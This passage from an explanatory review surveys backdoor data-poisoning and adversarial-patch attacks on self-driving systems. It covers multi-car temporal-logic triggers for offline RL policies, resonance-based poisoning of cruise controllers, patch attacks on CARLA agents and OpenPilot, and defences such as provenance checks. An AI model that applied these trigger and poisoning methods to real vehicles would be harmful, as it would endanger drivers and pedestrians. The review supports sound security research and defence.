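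Ordinary logic deals with statements that are true or false. Temporal logic adds when they must be true, using operators such as "eventually" (written $\mathbf{F}$) and "always" ($\mathbf{G}$). Let $p_t$ be a car's position at time $t$, $R$ a region of the road, and $[t_1,t_2]$ a time window. Chen and colleagues define three basic requirements, or predicates:

| Predicate | Formula | In plain words |
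|---|---|---|
| Reach | $\mathbf{F}_{[t_1,t_2]}\,(p_t \in R)$ | The car enters the region at some moment in the window |
| Avoid | $\mathbf{G}_{[t_1,t_2]}\,(p_t \notin R)$ | The car stays out of the region for the whole window |
| Stay | $\mathbf{G}_{[t_1,t_2]}\,(p_t \in R)$ | The car remains in the region for the whole window |

"And", "or" and "not" combine these predicates into longer descriptions. If $\varphi_1$ requires one car to reach a region ahead of the ego vehicle on the left, and $\varphi_2$ requires another to reach the matching region on the right in the same time window, then $\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2$ describes two cars passing together. The framework has three predicates, but the published search algorithm builds its triggers only from "reach".

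A true-or-false answer would give the program no way to distinguish a near miss from a manoeuvre that was nothing like the trigger. The program therefore calculates a satisfaction score, which is positive if the movement meets the description. In the usual form of such scores, let $d(p_t)$ be how far inside the region the car is, with a negative value if it is outside. The scores for one car are then

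$$\text{reach: } \max_{t\in[t_1,t_2]} d(p_t) \qquad\qquad \text{stay: } \min_{t\in[t_1,t_2]} d(p_t)$$

The score for "reach" is the car's best score at any moment, and the score for "stay" is its worst. When "and" joins two requirements, the combined score is the lower of the two. For example, if one car gets half a metre inside its region but the other comes no closer than four metres to its own, their scores are 0.5 and −4, so the joint manoeuvre scores −4 and fails.

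The attackers' cars in the simulator followed rule-based driver models that kept to a lane, overtook when there was room, or braked. The program ran these cars from various starting positions and speeds, scored the result, and changed the starting conditions at random if the score was not positive. The resulting movements obey the simulator's vehicle physics because a simulated car drove them. Test engineers use the same kind of logic to state what a safe car must always do and to search for violations.

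### Two-car triggers and their target actions

Chen and colleagues tested three patterns on a MetaDrive road with the ego vehicle in the middle of three lanes:

- In simultaneous passing, two cars pass the ego vehicle at the same time, one on each side.
- In passing with overtaking, one car passes on one side while the other overtakes.
- In braking with overtaking, a car ahead on the left brakes suddenly while the other overtakes.

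The target action was a sudden left turn or sudden braking. In the poisoned episodes, the team replaced the ego vehicle's recorded action with the target action and set the reward to half the maximum final reward. These episodes made up 10% of the data, and the team added an equal number of negative examples. The attacker did not need to know which algorithm the developer would use.

The main measure is the mission failure rate, the share of 100 drives in which the ego vehicle did not reach its destination. The table gives the closed-loop results on the left turn for a policy trained with the COptiDICE algorithm.

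| Map | Clean policy | Trigger pattern | Poisoned policy, no trigger | Poisoned policy, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0% | Simultaneous passing | 0% | 100% |
| | | Passing with overtaking | 0% | 100% |
| | | Braking with overtaking | 0% | 90% |
| Medium | 23% | Simultaneous passing | 15% | 100% |
| | | Passing with overtaking | 21% | 89% |
| | | Braking with overtaking | 34% | 73% |
| Hard | 18% | Simultaneous passing | 33% | 100% |
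| | | Passing with overtaking | 29% | 100% |
| | | Braking with overtaking | 21% | 56% |

The simultaneous passing trigger worked in every drive on every map. Braking with overtaking, which requires the most intricate timing, was the least effective, and the car still finished 44% of its drives on the hard map. Most of the reward comes from forward progress, so the reward figures show how abruptly a successful attack ended a drive. On the easy map, the policy poisoned with simultaneous passing earned an average reward of 368 without the trigger and 8 with it.

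The figures without the trigger are harder to interpret. With 100 drives, a rate near 20% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so the apparent improvement from 23% to 15% on the medium map may be due to chance. The rise from 18% to 33% on the hard map probably isn't. Chen and colleagues suggest that a policy already struggling with a difficult map has less capacity left for the backdoor. A developer with a clean policy for comparison might notice the difference.

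Sudden braking was a somewhat less effective target. Simultaneous passing again caused failure in every drive, but passing with overtaking caused failure in 85% of drives on the easy map and in 70% and 76% on the other two. Braking with overtaking caused failure in 81% of drives on the easy map and in 53% and 77% on the other two. Part of the difference could be that a car that brakes hard may be able to continue, whereas one that swerves off the road can't finish the route.

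Failed missions include both crashes and cars that stop for good. The measure counts these the same way, and it does not record injuries or damage to other vehicles. For the left turn, Chen and colleagues describe cars hitting the roadside. Sudden braking in traffic may cause a rear-end collision or only an aborted trip.

### The learning algorithm makes a difference

The same trigger had very different effects on policies trained with other algorithms. The next table shows results for simultaneous passing and the left turn. Each cell gives the mission failure rates of a clean policy, a poisoned policy without the trigger, and the poisoned policy with the trigger, in that order.

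| Algorithm | Easy map | Medium map | Hard map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 21% / 33% / 90% | 42% / 45% / 71% | 25% / 35% / 31% |
| BCQ | 0% / 0% / 69% | 22% / 28% / 83% | 0% / 37% / 78% |
| COptiDICE | 0% / 0% / 100% | 23% / 15% / 100% | 18% / 33% / 100% |

Behaviour cloning imitates the recorded actions. BCQ maximises reward but keeps the policy close to actions in the data, and COptiDICE limits its value estimates in a different way. Chen and colleagues report that the attack succeeded on all three. On the hard map, however, the behaviour-cloning policy failed slightly less often with the trigger than without it, so the trigger had no visible effect there. Poisoning alone raised the BCQ policy's failure rate on that map from zero to 37%, so the attack was not stealthy in that case.

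The attack's weak result against imitation learning matters because many end-to-end planners learn this way. Imitation learning ignores rewards, so changing them doesn't help the attacker. But the behaviour-cloning policies in this study drove poorly to begin with, and a better policy might also learn the backdoor better.

The team also tried two algorithms designed for safety. One, BC-safe, imitates only episodes with a low safety cost, meaning few dangerous events. It still failed 71% to 92% of drives with the trigger, compared with 35% to 48% without. The poisoned episodes were short and had low safety costs, so they passed the filter. Removing clean episodes with high safety costs would also have increased the poisoned share of the remaining data, which may be why, on the hard map, the trigger worked much better against BC-safe than against ordinary behaviour cloning.

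The other, a constrained decision transformer (CDT), did better. It failed 65% to 73% of drives with the trigger and 15% to 34% without it, and it kept about half or more of its normal reward with the trigger. Chen and colleagues suspect that its partly random choice of actions sometimes avoided the target action. However, CDT drove more slowly or completed less of the route, with a clean reward of 290 on the easy map compared with 388 for COptiDICE.

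### Near misses

Adding negative examples to the training data reduced the failure rate for incomplete versions of simultaneous passing from 100% of drives to between 0% and 11%. For incomplete versions of passing with overtaking, the rate on the two harder maps fell from 78% and 82% to between 10% and 13%. The paper's tables are inconsistent about which results belong to the medium map and which to the hard one, so these ranges are more reliable than a figure for either map alone.

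The test covers only some of the possible near misses. Chen and colleagues chose negative examples whose satisfaction score was below a cut-off well under zero, and they recreated similar situations for the test. Both the negative examples and the test left out movements that came closer to the trigger without completing it, which a careful tester would most want to try. A policy could still turn left in response to those movements.

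Moving the cut-off closer to zero adds near misses to the training data that look more like the trigger, but weakens the attack. On the easy map, the success rate fell from 100% to 91% for simultaneous passing and from 90% to 79% for braking with overtaking. The training data then contained almost identical situations with opposite correct answers, and the policy sometimes gave the wrong one. An attacker therefore has to accept either some accidental activations or some failed attempts.

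### A trajectory, or an arrangement of cars?

MetaDrive gave the policies a vector of 259 numbers at each step instead of camera images or raw lidar. The vector described the ego vehicle's motion, the next points on its route, and the distances to surrounding vehicles within 50 metres. The distances come from simulated laser readings, with no missed detections or confusion between a car and its shadow. A camera-based policy would have to learn to locate both cars before it could learn to react to them.

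The input vector, as described, holds the distances at one moment, but not earlier positions or the speeds of other cars. A policy that decides from that vector alone can't tell a car that has just overtaken from one that has been in the same place for a minute. Such a policy has probably learned to respond to an arrangement of cars rather than to the manoeuvre designed as the trigger.

One of the study's failed experiments fits this explanation. Chen and colleagues wanted simultaneous passing to activate the backdoor at only one speed, but it worked over a roughly threefold range of speeds. Adding negative examples with cars passing at other speeds did not help. This would be expected if the input lacked the relevant speeds. A test with two cars that held the final positions, without passing anyone, would show whether those positions alone activate the backdoor.

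The poisoning would also be harder outside a simulator. In MetaDrive, the attacker can generate a poisoned episode by running the simulation and saving the numbers. To poison recorded camera footage, an attacker would have to stage the manoeuvre repeatedly around a recording vehicle, or add moving cars to the video so that they match across several cameras and the lidar. The study tested poisoning rates from 10% to 40%. Higher rates made the trigger more effective but reduced the reward on normal drives, which would make the backdoor easier to notice.

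Two further tests provide only limited evidence about robustness. The team simulated fog by deleting 5% of the distance readings and rain by reducing the grip of the tyres. With simultaneous passing on the medium map, the COptiDICE policy failed 89% of drives in fog and 100% in rain. These changes omit most of the effects of bad weather on a camera or a real lidar. The team also reports that the size of the attackers' cars made little difference. But the clean scores listed for small, medium and large cars are the same as those for the easy, medium and hard maps, so the map may have changed along with the car.

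Nobody tested the triggers on a road or test track. Chen and colleagues argue that they could be carried out in practice because the simulated cars obeyed physical limits. This shows that a car could follow each path, but it would be harder to get two human drivers to do so on time around a third car whose driver or software may react. The search program could restart a failed attempt with new positions. Drivers on a motorway could also try again, but only if the ego vehicle stayed in a lane with free lanes on both sides.

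### A speed pattern that passes through an innocent car

An attacker with only one car can use a pattern of movement over time as the trigger. *BADControl*, by Burbano and colleagues (USENIX Security 2026), targets adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep a set distance from the vehicle ahead. The lead car triggers the backdoor by speeding up and slowing down in a particular rhythm.

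The researchers attacked two classical types of controller. A PID controller bases its command on the current error in the gap, the accumulated error, and how fast the error is changing. A linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR, combines several measurements, such as the gap and the relative speed, with fixed weights. Both have only a few parameters, which an attacker can shift by slightly altering the recorded driving data used to tune them.

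Unlike a neural network, such a controller does not learn to recognise a trigger. The attack exploits resonance, the effect that makes a swing go higher when someone pushes it in time with its own motion. Let $G(e^{j\omega})$ describe how the car and its controller respond to an oscillation of frequency $\omega$. The largest amplification at any frequency is

$$\lVert G\rVert_\infty = \sup_{\omega}\; \sigma_{\max}\!\left(G(e^{j\omega})\right)$$

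where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest gain from input to output at that frequency. Control engineers normally try to keep this number small. The attack changes the data to make it as large as possible, subject to limits on the size of each change and the share of the data affected, and it keeps the controller stable. In ordinary traffic, where little of the movement has the chosen rhythm, the car follows the vehicle ahead normally.

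In the simulated attack, an innocent car drives between the attacker and the victim. Its clean cruise controller copies the attacker's changes of speed, which passes them on to the victim. The victim's controller exaggerates each change and stops matching the timing of the cars ahead. In one run, the victim was still braking when the cars ahead had begun to speed up, and then accelerated to 100 km/h while they were slowing down. About 12 seconds after the attack began, it hit the innocent car at a speed difference of 19 km/h. The attacker's car was not involved in the collision.

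Burbano and colleagues ran 140 simulations in CARLA at motorway speeds. With the attacker's harder manoeuvres, the poisoned controllers crashed every time. With gentler ones, the poisoned PID controller crashed in 33% of runs and the poisoned LQR controller in 78%, while the clean versions never crashed. This difference is consistent with the measured amplification of about 1.5 for the poisoned PID controller and 5 for the poisoned LQR controller. For lane keeping, they used patches on the road to create the rhythm, and the poisoned car crossed the lane line by up to 62% of its width.

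The attacker's driver does not have to be very precise. Adding moderate random errors to the attacker's acceleration left the number of crashes unchanged, and the largest errors reduced it to about 60%. The manoeuvre worked as long as enough of the movement kept the right rhythm. An automated search for dangerous manoeuvres almost never found this one, because the attacker first has to let the gap grow.

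The team then tested the idea on two small robotic vehicles travelling at about one metre per second. The poisoned robot crashed in 50% of attempts with the gentlest speed changes and 100% with the two stronger levels, while the clean robot never crashed. These experiments confirm that the resonance works on real hardware, but the victim followed the attacker directly, so the step in which an innocent car passes the pattern on has been shown only in simulation.

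*BADControl* did not attack an end-to-end policy, and its result doesn't carry over directly to one. Many end-to-end systems use a classical controller to follow the path the policy plans, but a controller that only follows a path does not measure the distance to the car ahead. The attacker's rhythm would therefore have to appear in the planned path before it could affect the controller. The attacks also require different access. Burbano and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the engineers calculate the parameters and has a model of the vehicle's dynamics, whereas Chen and colleagues' attacker has to add whole episodes but can ignore the training method.

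### What a second car buys, and what it costs

Chen and colleagues also planted backdoors triggered by a single car passing or overtaking, with sudden braking as the target action, and report a 100% failure rate on all three maps. The figures for a single passing car on the medium and hard maps are doubtful because every number is identical to the result for two cars passing and a left turn, which is very unlikely for separate experiments. The overtaking results are not duplicates, and they also show a 100% failure rate.

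One car is therefore enough to trigger the backdoor, but a second makes accidental activation less likely. Any passing car would set off the single-car version, and the developer would probably discover the fault in the first hours of testing. A zigzagging car would be a rarer trigger, but Chen and colleagues point out that it would attract attention. Two cars can form a rare combination while each drives normally, and the combinations the researchers chose were rare in recorded traffic.

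The attack requires two drivers, who have to find the victim in a suitable lane and arrive together. When Chen and colleagues used more attacking vehicles without adding poisoned data, the policy's normal driving stayed about the same but the trigger succeeded less often. They conclude that more complex triggers need a higher poisoning rate, which means more altered recordings for someone to find.

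The trajectory-prediction studies offer some evidence the other way. The model that Messaoud and colleagues tested learned a trigger of two synchronised cars better than one based on a single car's position or manoeuvre alone, but the composite trigger, which needs only one car, worked about as well. In *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction*, using four attacking vehicles instead of one raised the success rate on HiVT from 91% to 98% but lowered the share of ordinary scenes with little added error from 95% to 71%. However, all 16 success rates for one to four vehicles, across four models, also appear in another of the paper's tables as the results for poisoning rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. One table is presumably wrong, so this is weak evidence that extra vehicles make the attack more successful.

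Even if the numbers are right, the studies define success differently. A prediction attack succeeds if the forecast is off by more than a metre, and disturbing more of the surrounding cars is likely to increase the error. Chen and colleagues needed the policy to recognise one coordinated pattern and respond with one action. Their result is the better guide to what an attacker would face with a driving policy, although it comes from a single simulator and is reported only as a graph.

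A longer pattern of movement by one car may be an easier way to make a trigger as rare as one that requires several cars. The rhythm in *BADControl* is specific enough for the backdoor to stay hidden in normal driving, and in Messaoud and colleagues' study, a car that slowed, sped up and slowed again was a better trigger than one that simply braked. Both of the attacked systems use information about the past. The policies that Chen and colleagues attacked apparently had none, which may be why that attack needed several cars at once. Driving models that take in video and recent motion, such as Alpamayo, could in principle learn a pattern that one driver performs over several seconds, but none of these studies tests that on an end-to-end policy.

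## What happens between a wrong model output and a crash

Other software converts the model's planned path into steering, throttle and braking, and in many designs some of that software can also reject the path. In simulation, such software has blocked steering attacks that had already succeeded against the model, but it did not block false commands to stop. Emergency braking prevented every accident caused by a false distance reading when it had its own source of data, but fewer than one in five when it relied on the attacked model.

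### The controller follows the path it receives

A policy that outputs waypoints needs a controller to follow them. Software works out the aim angle, which is the angle between the car's heading and a point on the planned path, and the controller converts that angle into a steering command. Many research agents use a PID controller, one of the types that Burbano and colleagues backdoored in *BADControl*. In its basic form, the steering command is

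$$u_t = K_P\,e_t + K_I\sum_{k\le t} e_k + K_D\,(e_t - e_{t-1})$$

where $e_t$ is the aim angle at time $t$, and the three constants set the weight of the current angle, the accumulated past angles and the latest change. If the accumulated term has a large weight, a false angle that lasts for only a few frames barely turns the wheel. If the false angle persists, the controller steers towards it, because it has no information about whether the path is sensible.

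### Three CARLA agents that stopped, and two that would not swerve

Wong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University measured how much of an attack gets past this surrounding code. They tested three agents from the CARLA Leaderboard, TCP (2022), NEAT (2021) and Rails (2021), and left their code and parameters unmodified for the main tests. All three use cameras but not lidar, and TCP and NEAT also receive satellite-positioning targets along the route. The researchers computed patches for each agent and placed them in Town 02, one of CARLA's simulated towns.

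A patch on a straight road stopped all three vehicles, so none completed the route. Three repeated runs with TCP gave the same result. The car did not stop for a patch of random noise, or for one computed without correcting for how colours appear in the simulator.

The steering patches were meant to send the car left into the opposing lane on the straight road and to make it go straight at a right turn. They changed the aim angles that TCP and NEAT predicted, but both cars still drove normally.

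A navigation rule protected TCP. If the predicted path points too far away from the next target on the route, the agent ignores the model's angle and steers towards the target. When Wong and colleagues disabled this rule, the patch made TCP leave its lane. NEAT has a similar rule, but it still made the right turn with the rule disabled, which they attribute to its PID controller absorbing the patch's effect. They then replaced the model's angle with a constant left turn. Both cars stayed in their lanes with the rules on and left them with the rules off, so NEAT's controller could not compensate for a sustained false command.

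The rule checks only direction, so it doesn't protect against a false stop. A simple rule that rejects unexplained stops would also be hard to write, since the model may have detected a pedestrian that isn't in the rule's inputs. An attacker who wants a car to brake therefore has an easier task than one who wants it to swerve. The same is probably true of a backdoor designed to cause sudden braking.

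Wong and colleagues worked out from the routes in all the Leaderboard scenarios that the navigation rules alone make steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in Town 02. Elsewhere, the outcome would depend on the controller and on how far the patch can bend the path.

These results come from two locations and from agents that are four or five years old. The researchers also switched off lighting effects on the patches, so their colours stayed the same in sun and shade, unlike those of a printed patch. They report steering results only for TCP and NEAT. Rails would have been a useful comparison because it receives no route targets to check its steering against. The threat model excludes false satellite positions, which could let an attacker exploit the navigation rule. Wong and colleagues cite earlier work in which such rules caused errors even in ordinary driving.

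### Emergency braking is only as good as its distance reading

Automatic emergency braking normally ignores the planned path. It estimates the time to collision from the gap to the vehicle ahead, $d$, and the closing speed, $v_{\text{rel}}$:

$$t_{\text{collision}} = \frac{d}{v_{\text{rel}}}$$

and brakes when this time falls below a threshold that depends on the car's own speed. The system can therefore override a policy that plans to drive into a stopped van, provided that the distance reading is correct.

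*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this condition matters in OpenPilot, Comma.ai software that owners can add to more than 300 car models. Its neural network predicts the car's path and the position of the vehicle ahead directly from camera images. The driver must supervise at all times, which makes OpenPilot a Level 2 system on the industry's scale of automation.

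Researchers connected OpenPilot to the MetaDrive simulator and ran closed-loop tests in which the car, travelling at 50 mph, caught up with a slower one. The six scenarios included another car cutting in and the car ahead braking to a standstill. The researchers simulated the effect of patches by changing the network's outputs by amounts that earlier studies had measured with real ones. One attack made the gap ahead look longer, another bent the planned path by 3%, and a third did both.

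For example, suppose the car is travelling at 50 mph, 19 metres behind a vehicle travelling at 30 mph. The gap is closing at 8.9 metres per second, so the time to collision is 2.1 seconds. The simulated braking system brakes fully below about 2.3 seconds at this speed, so it applies full braking. At this range, the attack added 38 metres to the estimated gap. That raises the calculated time to collision to 6.4 seconds, which is too long to trigger even the first stage of braking.

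Without any protection, every attacked run ended with the car colliding or leaving its lane. The table gives the share of these accidents that each form of protection prevented, based on about 120 runs per cell. The simulated driver brakes or steers 2.5 seconds after a warning or a visible hazard. The firmware limits block acceleration above 2 m/s² and braking harder than 3.5 m/s².

| Protection | False gap | Bent path | Both |
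|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking that uses the deceived model | 19.2% | 40.0% | 25.8% |
| Emergency braking with its own data | 100% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| Driver | 40.0% | 48.3% | 69.2% |
| Driver and firmware limits | 45.0% | 45.8% | 38.3% |
| Driver, limits, and braking that uses the deceived model | 50.8% | 47.3% | 50.0% |
| Driver, limits, and braking with its own data | 100% | 53.3% | 51.7% |

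An independent data source made the difference between 19% and 100% when the attack falsified the gap, but it made almost no difference when the attack bent the path, because emergency braking does not respond to lane position. Braking prevented some lane departures only because the car was also accelerating towards a slower vehicle and stopped before it left the lane, so it would have done nothing on an empty road.

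Chen, Xiao and colleagues note that emergency braking in some production cars may rely on the same network that an attack has misled, while other cars have separate sensors for it. Some cars disable emergency braking altogether while driver assistance is active.

The last column suggests that protections can interfere with one another. The driver alone prevented 69% of accidents. Adding the firmware limits lowered the rate to 38%, and adding emergency braking as well raised it to about half. The paper attributes the drop from 69% to emergency braking, which has priority over the driver's actions, but the firmware limits are a more likely cause, perhaps because the simulation applied them to the driver's corrections as well as to the software's commands.

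OpenPilot also had accidents in 12 of 120 runs without an attack. Ten of these happened when the vehicle ahead braked to a standstill. The attacked runs therefore include some accidents that would have happened anyway. The researchers also calculated the prevention rates on the assumption that the patch had worked, though they acknowledge that only some patches mislead the network and cause unsafe driving.

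### How much a driver or a remote supervisor can do

The simulated driver took 2.5 seconds to react, and a car at 50 mph covers 56 metres in that time. When Chen, Xiao and colleagues shortened the reaction time to one second, the driver alone prevented 77.5% of the accidents caused by a bent path. With a reaction time of 3.5 seconds, the driver prevented 40%. The simulated driver always pays attention and acts on fixed thresholds. A real driver may be looking elsewhere, but might also sense that the car is drifting before it crosses any threshold.

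NVIDIA's safety report describes what should happen when a system fails. A Level 2 system has to return control to the driver, and a Level 3 or 4 system has to keep operating safely until it reaches a "minimal-risk condition", which often means stopping somewhere safe. Both responses start only after the car detects a problem. A deceived or backdoored model returns a path in the usual format with no error message, so the car may not start either response unless another component flags the path.

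Remote supervisors have less time to react than a driver, because the mobile connection delays what they see and they may be watching several vehicles. They could not be expected to prevent a swerve that takes one second. They are more useful after a false stop, when they can check the cameras and get the car moving again, although a vehicle behind may already have hit it. If several cars stop at the same bus shelter, supervisors could also work out that something there is causing the stops.

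### Arbitration between two stacks

A more ambitious protection is a second driving system that plans its own path. NVIDIA uses this design in DRIVE AV, the driver-assistance software in the new Mercedes-Benz CLA. An end-to-end stack does the core driving, and a "parallel classical safety stack" adds redundancy and guardrails. On its product page, NVIDIA describes the classical stack as a safety-certified perception and planning stack and says Alpamayo is part of the end-to-end stack.

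According to Nikkei Business, an arbitration layer chooses in real time between the paths proposed by the AI model and the classical stack. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the car picked the safest and most comfortable path. Sarah Tariq, an NVIDIA vice president, said that this was usually the AI model's path. The car therefore usually follows the component most exposed to the attacks described in earlier sections, and uses the classical stack's path in the remaining cases.

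If a trigger makes the end-to-end model plan a swerve into a concrete barrier, and the classical stack has detected the barrier, the arbitration layer can reject the swerve and use the classical path. If the trigger instead makes the model plan to brake hard on an open road, neither the model's path nor the classical one hits anything ahead. A layer designed to favor the more cautious option might choose the braking, and another vehicle could hit the car from behind. NVIDIA does not explain in its posts about the CLA how the layer weighs caution against comfort, and none of the attack studies described so far tests a system of this kind.

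Switching to a second system helps only if that system drives well. Chen, Xiao and colleagues built a small neural network that received uncorrupted data and took over when its commands differed too much from OpenPilot's. Under the false-gap attack, it prevented nearly all forward collisions, but the car left its lane or hit a vehicle alongside in 66% of runs.

### What the two stacks have in common

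In *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, NVIDIA describes Alpamayo as paired with "independent safety checks". A simple calculation shows how much depends on the word "independent". Let $p$ be the probability that one stack misjudges a scene, and let $\beta$ be the share of those errors that have a cause common to both stacks. The probability that both misjudge the same scene is then roughly

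$$P(\text{both}) \approx \beta p + (1-\beta)^2 p^2$$

If two stacks each err in one scene in 1,000 and their errors have no shared causes, both err in one scene in a million. If 5% of the errors have a shared cause, both err in about one scene in 20,000, roughly 50 times as often. These figures are invented and describe accidental errors, whereas an attacker would look for a shared cause.

A shared camera is the most obvious common point of failure. An attacker who puts tape on the lens or alters the video feed affects every stack that uses the images. A patch is less certain to deceive two stacks, because a pattern computed for one network may not work on another, as with DERAIL.

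NVIDIA says that the two stacks provide redundancy "across AV sensing, planning and execution" and that the CLA's hardware includes diverse sensors, but its post doesn't specify which sensors feed which stack. RoboHorizon reports that the demonstration car had no lidar and ran everything on one chip. Radar would still give the classical stack a distance reading that tape on a camera can't change, but radar can't read lane markings, so a false path through a bend might still be hard to catch. Diverse sensors also don't fully solve the problem, because Wong and colleagues cite earlier work that produced physical objects able to evade models that combine camera and lidar data.

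If both stacks were trained on the same data, one attack on that data could affect both, and changing the hardware would not prevent it. A classical stack may plan with hand-written rules and still use a learned model to detect objects. If someone altered the shared fleet recordings so that a certain rider seemed to vanish, the end-to-end policy might drive on while the detector missed the rider. The arbitration layer would then have two unsafe paths to choose from. An attacker who changed only the recorded driving actions would probably affect just the end-to-end policy, because an object detector does not learn from those actions.

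Alpamayo could also become a common cause of failure. NVIDIA promotes it for labelling a developer's own driving clips and for grading smaller driving models. It can also output short decisions, such as "yield" or "change lanes", which a separate planner can take as input, according to an NVIDIA technical post. If a developer used a backdoored copy for any of these jobs, the same fault could reach the stack meant to catch it or the tests meant to expose it. NVIDIA presents these uses as options for developers and does not say that it built DRIVE AV's classical stack this way.

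### Which experiments resemble deployed cars?

The planners that Bouzidi and colleagues attacked with DERAIL apply no safety filter after choosing a path. The TCP and NEAT agents have a rule and a controller that can overrule the model. Most production systems are probably closer to TCP and NEAT in this respect, because hybrids of rules and learned models are common, and both NVIDIA and Waymo check the model's path with other software.

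Turing, a Japanese developer, appears to be an exception. At the September summit, it described a single model that controls the vehicle from camera images, according to Nikkei Business. It has tested the system in a seven-camera minivan in Tokyo and on snowy roads in Nagano. Tesla does not disclose in its release notes what, if anything, can override its network.

TCP's navigation rule also poorly represents the checks in a commercial car. It compares the path with the route but ignores other vehicles, so it would accept a path into the back of a van, which Waymo's and NVIDIA's checks are meant to catch. On the other hand, the rule depends on precise route targets from a simulator, while ordinary satellite positioning on a real street can be wrong by the width of a lane.

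DERAIL's collision rates are therefore best read as how often the model outputs dangerous paths. It is unknown how many of those paths a separate check would reject. A useful experiment would be to run the same attack against a planner with such a check, once with the check using the attacked camera and once using another sensor. Judging by the OpenPilot results, the two versions could perform very differently.

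### What happened when researchers tested production cars

Most tests on commercial vehicles have examined features simpler than end-to-end driving, especially traffic-sign recognition. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), an early example, reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system in real driving conditions.

A broader test had much weaker results. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published attacks on four unnamed car models from best-selling US brands. They used public sign-recognition models to compute patches meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from the cars. Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack method and public model, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original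 papers. On the public models, the team's versions of the attacks worked about as well as the originals or better, so poor replication doesn't explain the gap.

The two combinations that worked did so every time. For one of them, the original paper had reported a success rate below 20% when the patch was used on another model. Average transfer rates are therefore a poor guide to whether a particular car is vulnerable.

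Wang and colleagues traced much of the resistance to a form of memory that commercial systems commonly use. Once the car recognises a sign, it remembers the sign's type and position until it has driven past. To hide a sign, an attacker has to prevent recognition at every opportunity. If there are $n$ independent opportunities and the patch works at each with probability $q$, then

$$P(\text{hidden}) = q^n \qquad\qquad P(\text{false sign appears}) = 1-(1-q)^n$$

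If a car remembers a sign after detecting it once and has 20 chances to detect it, a patch that hides the sign 90% of the time will hide it throughout only 12% of approaches. This memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a fake sign, because the fake only has to succeed once. One that fools the model 10% of the time will succeed on 88% of approaches. When researchers applied this reasoning to published attacks with reported success rates of roughly 50% to 90%, some rates fell to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access.

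An end-to-end policy may have no such memory. A model that takes video as input can use earlier frames, but whether it keeps track of a stop sign that is no longer visible depends on its training.

In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) studied how flashing emergency lights affect object detectors, a hazard that needs no computed pattern. The work was prompted by 16 crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked emergency vehicles. They used the cameras of a Tesla Model 3, a second car whose maker they do not name, and five driver-assistance devices to film a car fitted with flashing emergency lights, then ran public object detectors on the footage. In a recording from the Tesla, three of the detectors detected the car with more than 90% confidence while the lights were off. With the lights on, their confidence fluctuated and at times fell below 40%, low enough for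 a system to lose track of the vehicle. The effect was mainly a problem in the dark.

The experiment does not show that Tesla's own software would miss the vehicle, because only the cameras, not the detectors, came from commercial products. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge this and note that investigators identified driver distraction as a primary cause of the crashes. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, told them it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to flashing emergency lights. Tesla replied that adversarial changes to the environment fall outside its programme for rewarding people who report security flaws.

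*Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes a "perspective-shift" attack that researchers from Munich presented in August. The attacker places a particular kind of tape over a camera or lidar sensor. The attacker needs physical access to the car, but both sensors are on the outside and owners rarely inspect them. Laskov's short account gives no measured effect on the car's driving.

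### The public record of real attacks

No backdoor attack on a production vehicle is publicly known as of early December 2026. Researchers have demonstrated backdoors in simulators, on recorded driving data and on small robotic vehicles. The 16 Tesla crashes are evidence of a dangerous failure on real roads, but nothing suggests that anyone tampered with the cars' training data.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none has occurred. A crash caused by a backdoor could look like an ordinary failure, particularly if another car's movement triggered it. To tell the difference, investigators would need the model's parameters and probably its training data, which usually stay with the developer. Even for the Tesla crashes, Feldman and colleagues write that neither the industry nor NHTSA had disclosed the technical causes. Insurers are already preparing for such cases. Sompo Japan told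 the September summit that it automatically adds cover for victims' costs to its voluntary motor policies so that it can pay quickly after hacking or an accident with no known cause, according to Nikkei Business.

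## Detecting, removing and preventing backdoors and adversarial inputs

A developer can look for an attack in the training data, limit its effect during training, examine the finished model, or check the inputs while the car drives. Researchers have reported success at each of these stages, but usually against only one kind of attack. For example, smoothing the recorded actions removed most of the effect of a backdoor that made a car brake, but the car still failed every drive when the backdoor was designed to make it turn left.

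### Checking the data before training

A provenance record lists where each recording came from, who handled it and what they changed. A developer can store a cryptographic fingerprint of each file when the car uploads it and compute the fingerprint again before training. If anyone has edited the file since the upload, the fingerprints will differ. This check would expose a supplier who rewrote actions and rewards in the developer's own recordings, but not a compromised data logger, because the logger's file is already false when the developer takes the first fingerprint. Burbano and colleagues recommend that developers audit their data sources and that policymakers encourage stronger provenance checks, but they did not test either measure.

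The content of the recordings can also reveal an attack. In their 2023 study of path prediction, Messaoud and colleagues used the map to measure how often vehicles left the road. When the attacker's false path was a curve, this rate rose from 5% in clean data to 9% with 10% of the scenes poisoned, and to about 17% with 30% poisoned. The rate stayed below 5% when the false path was a braking manoeuvre, because a braking car remains in its lane.

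They also tried to reduce the work of manual inspection. A clustering algorithm grouped 9,041 recorded paths by shape, so that similar false paths would tend to land in the same group. If a share $q$ of a group is poisoned, a reviewer who looks at $n$ random samples from it misses all the poisoned ones with probability

$$P(\text{miss}) = (1-q)^n$$

If half the samples in a group are poisoned, the chance that seven randomly chosen samples are all clean is below 1%. Messaoud and colleagues calculated that a reviewer would need to inspect fewer than 200 samples in total, even at a 5% poisoning rate.

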